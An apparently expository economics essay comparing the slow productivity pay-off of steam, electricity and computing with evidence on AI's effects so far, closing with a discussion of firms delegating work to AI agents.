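Earlier technologies are the main evidence on how fast machines can take over new kinds of work. Economists call the most important ones general-purpose technologies, a term that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg made standard in a 1995 paper. These technologies, such as steam, electricity and computing, spread across the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. People still have to invent the uses. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's explanation that most such technologies open up opportunities rather than offer complete solutions.

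All three technologies had their largest effect on productivity decades after the breakthrough. The reasons for the delay differed, and greater intelligence would have helped with some of them much more than others.

### From one motor to hundreds

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David published *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which compared the slow gains from computers with the slow gains from electric power. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) His main example was the factory.

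A nineteenth-century factory usually had a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned a metal shaft that ran along the ceiling for the length of the building, and leather belts carried the motion from the shaft to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Estimates of the power needed just to turn them range from a third to three quarters of the engine's output. A breakdown could stop the entire factory. The machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order.

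Factories began using electric motors around 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This changed very little, and steam was often still cheaper in large plants.

During the 1890s some factory owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off a department that had no work, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so even a 25 percent saving reduced the total cost by less than 1 percent.

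The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could now arrange machines in the order the work was done, and overhead cranes could move materials through space that the shafts had blocked. Buildings could be lighter and single-storey. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who, after switching to electric drive, often got 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, so he had a reason to stress the successes. But some customers were just as enthusiastic. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

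Most factories took much longer to switch. The table combines figures from Devine, David and Wright, and David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving American factory machines |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
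| 1929 | 78% |

Homes were also slow to adopt electricity. Only 3 percent had electric lighting at the turn of the twentieth century, two decades after the invention of the light bulb (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*).

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. According to Devine, factory output rose by 64 percent in that decade, while hours worked fell by 5 percent and the stock of capital grew by only 8 percent. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Productivity in the whole private economy grew by only about 2 percent a year, because farming and other sectors changed less.

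### Old factories that still worked

By 1904, most observers expected unit drive to replace other methods for nearly all large machines. So engineers knew the solution for at least 15 years before the surge, but most factories did not use it.

David's main explanation is that the old factories still worked. An owner might keep one even though a new plant would be better, because they have already paid for the old one.

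| Cost per unit of output | Old plant | New electric plant |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | $50 | $35 |
| Materials and power | $40 | $40 |
| Building and equipment | Already paid | $20 |
| Total still to pay | $90 | $95 |
| Total if wages rise by half | $115 | $112.50 |

At the original wages, the owner saves $5 a unit by keeping the old plant. A new competitor would build an electric plant, because it would have to pay to build an old-style one too. If wages rise by half, even the existing owner gains by switching.

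Something like this happened in the United States in the 1920s. Industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, relative to other prices, after the First World War and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. Electricity also became much cheaper when large regional power companies replaced small generators, a change that required politics as well as engineering. Investment was high, so firms were building new plants anyway. David and Wright think this combination caused the productivity surge, and that technology alone doesn't adequately explain it.

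Firms also needed people who could design the new factories. David, quoted by Pethokoukis, says engineers had to work out the details for many kinds of plant in many places, which gradually built up a body of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers. A superhuman system could have shortened this part of the delay most. It could also have improved generators sooner, but scrapping a working factory still would not have been worthwhile until the savings covered the cost.

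There is a simple mathematical reason why the largest productivity gains tend to come late. Suppose a new method cuts costs by a share $s$, and a share $D$ of production uses it. Average cost is then $1 - sD$, and

$\text{productivity growth} = \dfrac{s \times \text{yearly rise in } D}{1 - sD}$

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, so $D$, the share of production using the new method, rises fastest at about 50 percent. Productivity growth peaks slightly later because the denominator shrinks as $D$ rises. If the new method cuts costs by 25 percent, growth peaks when $D$ is about 54 percent. American factories passed 50 percent at about the start of the 1920s productivity surge.

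David warns against treating this match as a forecast for computers. He says that similar numbers are more likely than not a coincidence, and that the path of a new technology depends on decisions nobody has made yet. Ristuccia and Solomou, two Cambridge academics, use the spread of electricity to challenge the broader idea that a general-purpose technology must bring a lasting rise in productivity.

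### Steam and the missing science

Steam took even longer than electricity. Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam engines still supplied no more power in Britain than water wheels did. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimates how much steam engines and railways together added to yearly labour productivity growth, and compares this with the contribution of computing and telecommunications in the United States.

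| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing and telecoms in the United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years, counting to the start of steam's best period. The abstract of the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), gives about 100 years, which is consistent with counting to the end of that period.

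Early steam engines ran at low pressure and burned so much coal that water power remained competitive in many places. High-pressure engines needed far less coal, but they required much better boilers, and the theory of heat did not explain their advantage until about 1850. By the early twentieth century, the best engines used less than a tenth of the coal that engines before Watt had needed for the same power.

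Much of steam power's delay came from missing knowledge. A superhuman engineer in 1770 could probably have shortened it by decades, but would still have needed metalworkers who could make a boiler that didn't burst.

The effects were also modest. Even at its peak, steam added less than half a percentage point a year to British growth. Crafts concludes that computing made its impact quite fast by historical standards, and that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much of it so soon.

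### Computers and the productivity figures

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966 but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. Economists called this the productivity paradox.

David sorted the explanations into three groups: the statistics missed real gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the gains needed a long period of adjustment. He favoured the third but accepted that the statistics missed some gains. For example, customers benefited when airlines began taking telephone bookings at any hour, but measured output did not rise.

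Businesses also had little computing equipment at first. In 1979, office and computing machines provided less than 2 percent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment. David estimated that computers had spread through the economy by the late 1980s about as far as electrification had spread through factories by the start of the twentieth century.

Many firms also used their new machines in old ways. Personal computers often served as terminals for a central mainframe, which used only a small fraction of their computing power. David compares this to factories that added electric motors but kept the shafts and belts. Firms tended to start with whatever was easiest to change, which improved how documents looked more than how work was organised.

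Growth in output per hour in American business then rose from 1.54 percent a year in 1991 to 1995 to 2.43 percent a year in 1996 to 2001. Computing's contribution to that growth rose by 0.92 percentage points, enough to account for the whole increase.

This fits David's theory in outline but less well in detail. The contribution came from firms buying more computers and from manufacturers making better ones. In the rest of the economy, total factor productivity added 0.47 percentage points to growth, down from 0.61. If firms had been reorganising their work as factories did in the 1920s, that figure should have risen. After 2000, industries that used computers provided more of the growth, which fits David's theory better.

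The boom was short, and from about 2005 American output per hour grew at roughly half the rate of the previous decade. Other rich countries slowed too, including some where growth had never risen much. Syverson's slides, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022), show that growth fell after 2004 in 27 of 32 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In Australia it fell from 2.2 to 1.2 percent a year. By contrast, David and Wright say the surge of the 1920s began a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

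### The productivity J-curve

A new technology may look like a failure in the statistics at first, even when it is working. Firms spend time redesigning jobs, training staff and cleaning up data. Statisticians count a new machine as an investment but mostly miss this work, because it involves no sale and no purchase that looks like equipment.

Suppose ten workers each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, two of them stop making goods and reorganise the firm around a new computer system. The two then return to production, and each of the ten workers makes goods worth $120,000 a year.

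| | Before | Two years of redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Value of the redesign work, at cost | $0 | $200,000 a year | $0 |
| Measured productivity per worker | $100,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| Productivity with the redesign treated as investment | $100,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |

During the redesign, measured productivity falls by 20 percent, although the workers are doing just as much useful work. Afterwards, measured productivity is too high, because the statistics don't count the $400,000 the firm put into the redesign as an investment. If a machine at that price would need to earn $100,000 a year to cover its wear and a normal return, then $100,000 of the extra output each year is the return on the redesign, but the statistics count all the extra output as better productivity. The name comes from the line of measured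 productivity, which dips and then climbs like a J.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson modeled this effect and applied the model to American data. They estimate that total factor productivity was 11.3 percent higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017. Software explains more of the gap than hardware.

Most of the slowdown remains after correcting the official figures, which understated growth both before and after 2004. Between 2004 and 2017 the gap widened by only about 0.3 percent a year, far less than the fall in growth. The gap was still widening in 2017, so measured growth had not yet begun to overstate the gains from computing.

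Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI was having a similar effect, which was small but growing. The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI after a few years of weak productivity figures. However, a technology that never pays off would also begin with a dip, since firms would spend the same time reorganising and get nothing back. Economists can't distinguish the two cases from early figures.

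### First use and deep use

The delay fell from about 80 years for steam to about 40 for electricity. Whether it fell again for computing depends on the starting date. It was about 25 years counting from the microprocessor in the early 1970s, but about 45 counting from the first commercial computers in the early 1950s. The starting date for AI is just as uncertain. A delay of 12 years would put the pay-off in 2024 counting from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, or in 2034 counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022.

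Broader evidence suggests that technologies reach new places sooner than they used to. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published a study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer ones faster. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in when technologies arrived, but falling further behind in how much they used each one.

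Electrification had the same two stages. A factory that used one large electric motor to turn its old shafts counted as fully electrified, though it had gained very little. David found that the productivity surge of the 1920s coincided with the spread of motors on individual machines.

People have started using AI very quickly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor discussing an August 2024 survey, which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. But AI use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, a level the researchers thought might raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent.

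Those figures imply that AI made each hour of use about 25 percent more productive. If people used it with the same benefit for half of all working hours, labour productivity would rise by 12.5 percent. That would be a large but one-time gain, and it doesn't include anything firms might gain by reorganising.

The survey is more than two years old, and AI systems can do far more than they could then. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that a survey of adults leaves out AI that runs inside business software and probably misses the heaviest users. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that personal computers were expensive, whereas a chatbot can be free. They think AI may be spreading more slowly than computers did when adoption is measured by hours of use.

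### The pace of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between new AI methods, the products people build with them, and the use of those products. Laboratories can improve the methods quickly, but adoption is slower because people have to change their habits and learn to avoid a product's risks, and organisations have to change their rules and routines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

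*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that social media, search engines and smartphones are better comparisons because they became widely used within years. This is a fair objection to a forecast of how many people will use AI, but a weaker argument about economic gains, because smartphones and social media spread during years when productivity growth slowed. Individuals could adopt them without changing how their employers worked.

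Its other, more important reply is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, but weak evidence of what the technology will eventually do. That is right. The history of electricity is evidence about how long a technology takes to pay off. An AI that could do nearly all mental work might still bring much larger changes than electricity did, even if they took just as long.

### Can AI shorten its own delay?

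AI has two advantages over the dynamo. It reaches users through computers and networks that already exist, while electricity needed power stations and wires. It can also do some of the work of putting itself to use, but people had to redesign factories for the dynamo themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the AI model in a social media feed needs ordinary code around it, sometimes about a million lines, which programmers had to write by hand. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that AI now writes much of that kind of code. It reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90 percent of its own code. A shortage of experts, like the shortage of experienced factory architects that slowed electrification, would be much less of a problem if an AI that could do their work could run as thousands of copies.

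AI is also getting cheaper much faster than electricity did. The real price of electric power fell by 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, about 7 percent a year over the next decade, and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. The price of AI for a given task falls by about 75 percent a year, according to Kording and Marinescu. But David argues that the pace of a transition depends less on the price of the new input than on how hard it is to change everything around it. Free power would have saved a factory very little without a new layout, because power was such a small part of its costs.

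An insurance office that uses AI to draft its letters but still passes every claim across five desks is in much the same position as a factory with one large motor. The office would gain far more by letting the AI settle simple claims and sending only the difficult ones to people. AI could design that process, but managers would have to give up their say over individual claims, and some clerks would lose their jobs.

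Systems used for dangerous work also need testing where people will use them. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At a Michigan hospital system, it missed two thirds of cases while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients, and performed much worse than its developer had reported. A better program would make fewer mistakes, but a careful hospital would still want to test it on its own patients first.

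Liability can delay a system's use even after it passes its tests. Hospitals and insurers know roughly who will pay when a doctor makes a mistake, but if the doctor was following an AI's mistaken advice, the blame could fall on the doctor, the hospital or the developer. Insurers base their prices on past claims, which take years to build up. A superhuman system could draft sensible liability rules quickly, but a legislature or a court would have to adopt them.

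These obstacles don't apply equally to all work. A software company has little old equipment to scrap, can test a change in minutes, and can usually reverse it if it fails, so an estimate of decades seems much too long. A hospital or a power company has expensive buildings and strict safety rules, so the slow adoption of electricity is a better guide. New firms may move fastest in any industry because they have no old routines to replace. In the 1920s, companies building new factories could choose unit drive from the start. A new insurer could likewise plan its work around AI, or even let AI systems run most of the firm.

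## Has AI raised productivity so far?

Researchers have measured the largest gains from AI on single tasks. Gains in whole firms are mostly smaller, and it is hard to find any gain in national statistics that clearly comes from AI use.

### Single tasks

Early trials of AI found large productivity gains. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists trials in which programmers finished a set task 56 percent faster with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type, and customer-support agents became 14 to 15 percent more productive, with novices gaining 34 percent. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) adds three field experiments in which 4,867 software developers completed 26 percent more tasks with AI.

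A trial in early 2025 found instead that AI slowed developers down. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, paid 16 experienced developers to work on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), this was about 56 percent longer than the developers had expected, which implies that they expected AI to save roughly a quarter of their time.

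*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that AI slowed developers by 19 or 24 percent, depending on how the average effect is defined. The share of tasks on which AI helped is even less certain and could be anywhere from 3 to 82 percent, because developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way.

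METR (2026) has since published a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so the second trial doesn't prove a speed-up. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these estimates, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back certain tasks. One developer avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

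A trial can miss a real gain completely if developers keep out the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on three of them and makes no difference to the other seven. Across all ten tasks, AI saves 15 percent of the developer's time. But if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

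Workers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR doubts that the effect is so large. Its own staff, who know how wrong such estimates have been before, gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined.

Trials outside programming have also had mixed results. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), participants who finished the tasks saved 20 percent of their time with an AI design tool. Most of the gain went to product managers, who saved time on the simpler tasks. Professional designers saved time only on the most complex task, and their overall saving was not statistically significant.

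In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The human-AI teams made 50 percent more ads per worker, and their ads had better text. But a human pair counts as two workers and a human-AI team as one, so a human-AI team that made 75 ads would have 50 percent higher output per worker than a human pair that made 100.

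### From a task to a working week

A tool that saves a lot of time on some tasks may save little of the working week. For example, if it saves 30 percent of the time on tasks that fill a fifth of the week, it saves 6 percent of working hours. The table uses invented numbers to show what could then happen to that saving.

| Assumption, each added to those above | Share of working hours saved |
|---|---|
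| The tool saves 30% of the time on a fifth of the work | 6% |
| A third of the saving goes on checking and correcting | 4% |
| A quarter of the rest goes on waiting for colleagues | 3% |
| Half of the staff use the tool | 1.5% |
| Such jobs make up 40% of all working hours | 0.6% |

If people use the saved time as productively as the rest of their week, output per hour across the economy gets a one-time increase of about 0.6 percent. The trial that measured 30 percent could still be accurate, because none of the steps in the table involves the technology failing.

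Checking AI's answers can by itself use up much of the time AI saves. Lijo assumes that a person reviews every answer on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks. Review time then limits the speed-up from GPT-5 to 3.6 times, because reviewing takes about 28 percent as long as doing the work by hand. A better model would need fewer corrections, but even a perfect one could not exceed that limit if people kept checking every answer as carefully.

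People can save more time by checking AI's work less, but they then miss more mistakes. Lijo therefore argues for considering the time saved together with the extra errors that get through. For example, if AI saves $60 of time on each task but one extra error gets through in every 50 tasks, it is worth using as long as an error costs less than $3,000. That is more likely to be true of a newsletter's first draft than of a tax return.

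A large office trial shows a similar shrinkage. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, got a Microsoft AI assistant inside their email, document and meeting software. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email because of the assistant, a cut of 31 percent in email time but 9 percent of a 40-hour week. Across everyone who received the tool, including people who hardly used it, the average saving was 1.3 hours, or about 3 percent of the week.

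Workers used the assistant most often in video meetings, but spent just as long in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues point out that workers can change how they handle email on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. Regular users gained about four extra hours a week of uninterrupted time, but they did not write significantly more documents. The researchers could not see the content of the work, so they do not know whether people did better work in those hours.

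### Inside firms

Software companies have gone furthest in changing how they work, and they keep detailed records. Programmers submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague usually reviews before merging it into the main code.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026. Output per person nearly doubled, but only in the tenth month. Measured against their own earlier output, developers produced about 12 percent more when they started using AI, and the gain grew to about 50 percent with practice.

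The extra changes were larger than earlier ones, and more of them were new features and bug fixes, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the increase. However, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. So far the company has not had to undo or repair a larger share of its changes, but some software faults take years to appear.

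The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The gains came mostly in codebases the company had started since 2022, with hardly any in older ones. Electric motors likewise helped most in factories that owners could design from scratch.

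*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) covers tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in early 2026. Those who took up AI coding agents merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. Microsoft sells one of the two agents in the study. The researchers warn that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. A company could release twice as many new features without selling more software if customers didn't want them or the sales team couldn't keep up.

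Managers across the wider economy report much smaller gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent reported that it had no effect on their productivity over the past three years. The average gain over those three years was 0.29 percent. In Britain, the largest gain in any industry was 0.8 percent, in information and communications.

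These averages are rough because executives chose from five answers, and the researchers counted every "small" gain as 2.5 percent and every "large" one as 7.5 percent. An executive who suspected a gain of half a percent might well have reported none, since few firms could detect such a change among everything else that affects their sales.

Low use explains part of the result. In a companion survey, American employees said they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, which is 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week. If AI made those hours 25 percent more productive, as the 2024 survey of American adults implied, the total gain would be about 1.1 percent. That is still more than executives reported, so firms either fail to notice some of the gain or lose it before it raises their overall productivity. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes use among American workers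 as widespread but shallow. People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of the workers use it.

Payroll records don't depend on managers' memories. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, pay and hours had changed no differently for chatbot users than for similar people who didn't use chatbots. The data rule out an average effect above 2 percent.

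Most users said chatbots had helped them, and 85 percent of them had moved the time saved to other tasks. Some of those tasks existed only because of AI. About 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26 percent involved fitting AI into the workplace. Teachers, for example, had to look for homework written by chatbots. One in ten teachers who had never used chatbots had extra work because of them.

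The Danish result is weaker evidence about productivity than about pay. A clerk who processes more forms in the same hours for the same salary is more productive, but payroll records would not show it. The firm may keep the gain as profit or pass it to customers through lower prices. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not check whether this happened.

The time savings were also small. *Study*, a news article by Rowe (2025) about an earlier version of the research, puts the average at 3 percent. The data rule out a pay rise of about 3 percent for users, so employers did not pass on all of the savings as pay. But most of the savings could have become extra output without showing up in the records.

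### Output per hour

American output per hour was 2.4 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's preliminary figure, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower. The table compares the revised figure with the record.

| Period | Growth in American output per hour, a year |
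|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has clearly improved since the 2010s. But the faster period began three years before ChatGPT, and growth in the latest year was barely above that period's average. In manufacturing, output per hour fell 0.1 percent over the year. If AI has added much to growth, other sources of growth must have slowed at the same time.

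News reports tend to concentrate on single quarters, which are a poor guide. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 4.9 percent in the third. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so 4.9 percent means a rise of about 1.2 percent in three months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first put the third-quarter rate at 3.6 percent. Earlier in the year, it had also raised its productivity figures for 2024 and 2025, mostly because people had worked fewer hours than it had estimated.

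The gain American executives reported in the survey comes to about 0.1 percent a year. Revisions to the national productivity figures are often larger than that, so those figures can't be used to confirm or refute it.

### Why building data centres is different

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Axios reported in November that an upward revision to the figure reflected investment in AI as well as consumer spending. This investment is real economic activity, but it is the cost of providing AI. The benefit of using AI has to come later.

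Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, of which $6 billion pays for imported chips. Statisticians count the full $10 billion as investment and subtract the $6 billion of imports, so GDP is $4 billion higher that year, even if the data centre is never used. If the company builds an identical data centre the next year, GDP stays at the higher level but does not grow further, because construction adds to growth only while spending on it keeps rising.

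The gain from using AI appears when the data centre's customers produce more, or the same amount with less. An insurer that rents computing power to settle claims treats the rent as a cost, like electricity. The rent doesn't count towards GDP separately, because it is already part of the price of the insurance. The insurer's use of AI raises GDP only if it lets staff handle more policies or move to other productive work.

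Output per hour includes what chip designers and data-centre builders produce, so a boom in well-paid chip design could raise the average even if no other business had gained anything from using AI.

### Benefits that GDP misses

GDP barely counts free services. Suppose people who used to pay $200 for a simple legal letter now get one just as good from a free chatbot, and spend the $200 on restaurant meals instead. Total spending is the same, and GDP may hardly change, but these people now have both the letter and the meals.

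A cheap pill that replaces a $30,000 operation can lower GDP, and so can clean water, if households stop buying water from resellers. The American figures for output per hour also leave out government and non-profit institutions, which run most schools and many hospitals. If an AI tutor helped every public school child learn to read a year earlier, those figures would not change until the children had jobs.

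GDP can also miss harm, such as the time teachers spend checking whether chatbots wrote their students' homework. Nobody has a good estimate of the net effect of these omissions. They could be large in medicine and education, but they don't explain why executives see so little effect on their own sales.

Firms may also still be in the early dip of the J-curve, and most of the data are older than the strongest AI systems. The Danish payroll records end in December 2024, the executive survey in January 2026, and the software company's records in April 2026.

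### Two readings of the same figures

The evidence from executives and Danish payrolls supports people who expect AI to spread slowly. Their case is strongest for the period up to the start of 2026, by which time most firms had adopted AI but it had barely raised their sales per employee.

Optimists put more weight on the direction of change. METR's estimate for developers who took part in both trials moved from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within a year, and the software company's gains kept growing as its staff gained experience. Some also see AI's effect in national productivity figures. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the jump in American productivity in the third quarter of 2025 to heavy investment in AI. This is weak evidence because it covers only one quarter and concerns investment in AI rather than its use.

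The executives predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, nearly five times the gain they reported for the past three. American executives predict about 2.3 percent. Yotzov and colleagues note that the executives they survey have a good record of forecasting their own sales a year ahead. Predicting the effect of a new technology over three years is harder, and many of these executives barely use AI. Even if the 1.4 percent forecast is right, the gain would be less than half a percent a year.

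None of this limits how much a superhuman system could add. The tool that saved 30 percent of the time on a task had a small effect because it helped with only a fifth of the work and only half of the staff used it. Suppose instead that everyone used a system that saved 80 percent of the time on three fifths of the work, and that checking its output took up only a tenth of the time saved. The system would save 43 percent of all working hours, and output per hour would rise by about three quarters if people used the saved time equally productively.

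## Could a superhuman system get round human limits by acting itself?

A system that saves people 43 percent of their working hours is still a tool that people have to use. Many of the obstacles that sceptics describe arise because a person has to act on the machine's answer. The patient has to pick the right condition from a list, the physician has to accept a correction, and a city employee has to remember to send the new letter. If a superhuman system could act on its own answers, it would not depend on any of these people.

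Letting the system act itself is the best reply to the sceptics, because it replaces thousands of decisions about whether to follow advice with one decision about whether to delegate. The dermatology physicians accepted 64 percent of their assistant's good corrections. A hospital that let the assistant decide would get all of its answers, good and bad.

A system could get round people by doing the work itself, by running a new firm that takes customers from slower ones, or by inventing something that makes an obstacle irrelevant.

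### Doing the work

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) illustrates the goal with an instruction from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. To do that, an agent would have to choose a product, order it, set a price and deal with complaints, which are most of the steps between having an answer and benefiting from it.

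Acting helps most where the obstacle is inertia. American cities dropped many of their new letters because nobody had the job of sending them, and an agent with the address list and standing permission would have sent them every month. An agent with authority over a program could also write, test and install a security patch without waiting for a volunteer to find time.

People can also delegate only some decisions. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which the best approach was close to letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough and leaving the other cases to people.

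### Replacing slow firms

A new insurer that lets AI settle simple claims can win customers by offering cheaper policies, without having to persuade the managers of an old insurer to reorganise. Its customers don't need an opinion about AI, so competition can spread a better method even if most existing firms reject it.

There are early signs of such firms. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites research finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than others of the same age and have flatter hierarchies. Their smaller size suggests that they organise their work differently, but it doesn't prove that they are better.

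Competition puts pressure on slow organisations only where customers can switch. Nobody is going to lay a second set of water mains under the same streets, and a new hospital needs a licence, a building and usually the approval of whoever pays for its patients' care, so slow organisations in these industries can stay slow for a long time.

### Inventing around the obstacle

A system could also invent things that reduce the need for whatever is scarcest, such as Amodei's single-dose malaria vaccine. In Restrepo's model, scarce work becomes more expensive until it is worth automating. Hadfield and Koh describe how agents could acquire the practical know-how needed to automate such work. The agents' work produces data that makes them better at the job, and the firm copies the improvement to every agent it runs.

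A superhuman system can get round a human limit by acting itself when the scarce thing is only a means to something else, as pipes are to clean water, but not when people want the scarce thing itself, such as a house on a particular street or a say in how their city changes.

### Why firms stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work well, and why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. He answered that buying work from outsiders and organising it within a firm both have costs. Buying from outsiders means finding them, negotiating and enforcing contracts. A firm avoids some of that by letting a manager direct employees, but managers make more mistakes as a firm grows. A firm stops growing when organising one more job internally costs as much as buying it from outsiders.

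Hadfield and Koh point out that many of the costs of running a large firm come from human limits. People can't pass on everything they know, and most would rather not work, so firms pay for meetings and supervision. AI agents could exchange information almost instantly, and developers might be able to design them not to shirk. If so, a firm made of agents could grow well past the size at which a human firm becomes unmanageable.

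Agents could also make markets cheaper to use by searching for suppliers and negotiating contracts. Under Coase's argument, AI could therefore make firms larger or smaller, depending on whether the cost of organizing work inside a firm falls faster than the cost of using the market.

### Competence and coordination

In a Google DeepMind paper, Imas and colleagues focus on costs inside the firm. They argue that AI will transform the economy when it crosses two thresholds, one for how well agents do their tasks (competence) and one for how well they work together (coordination).

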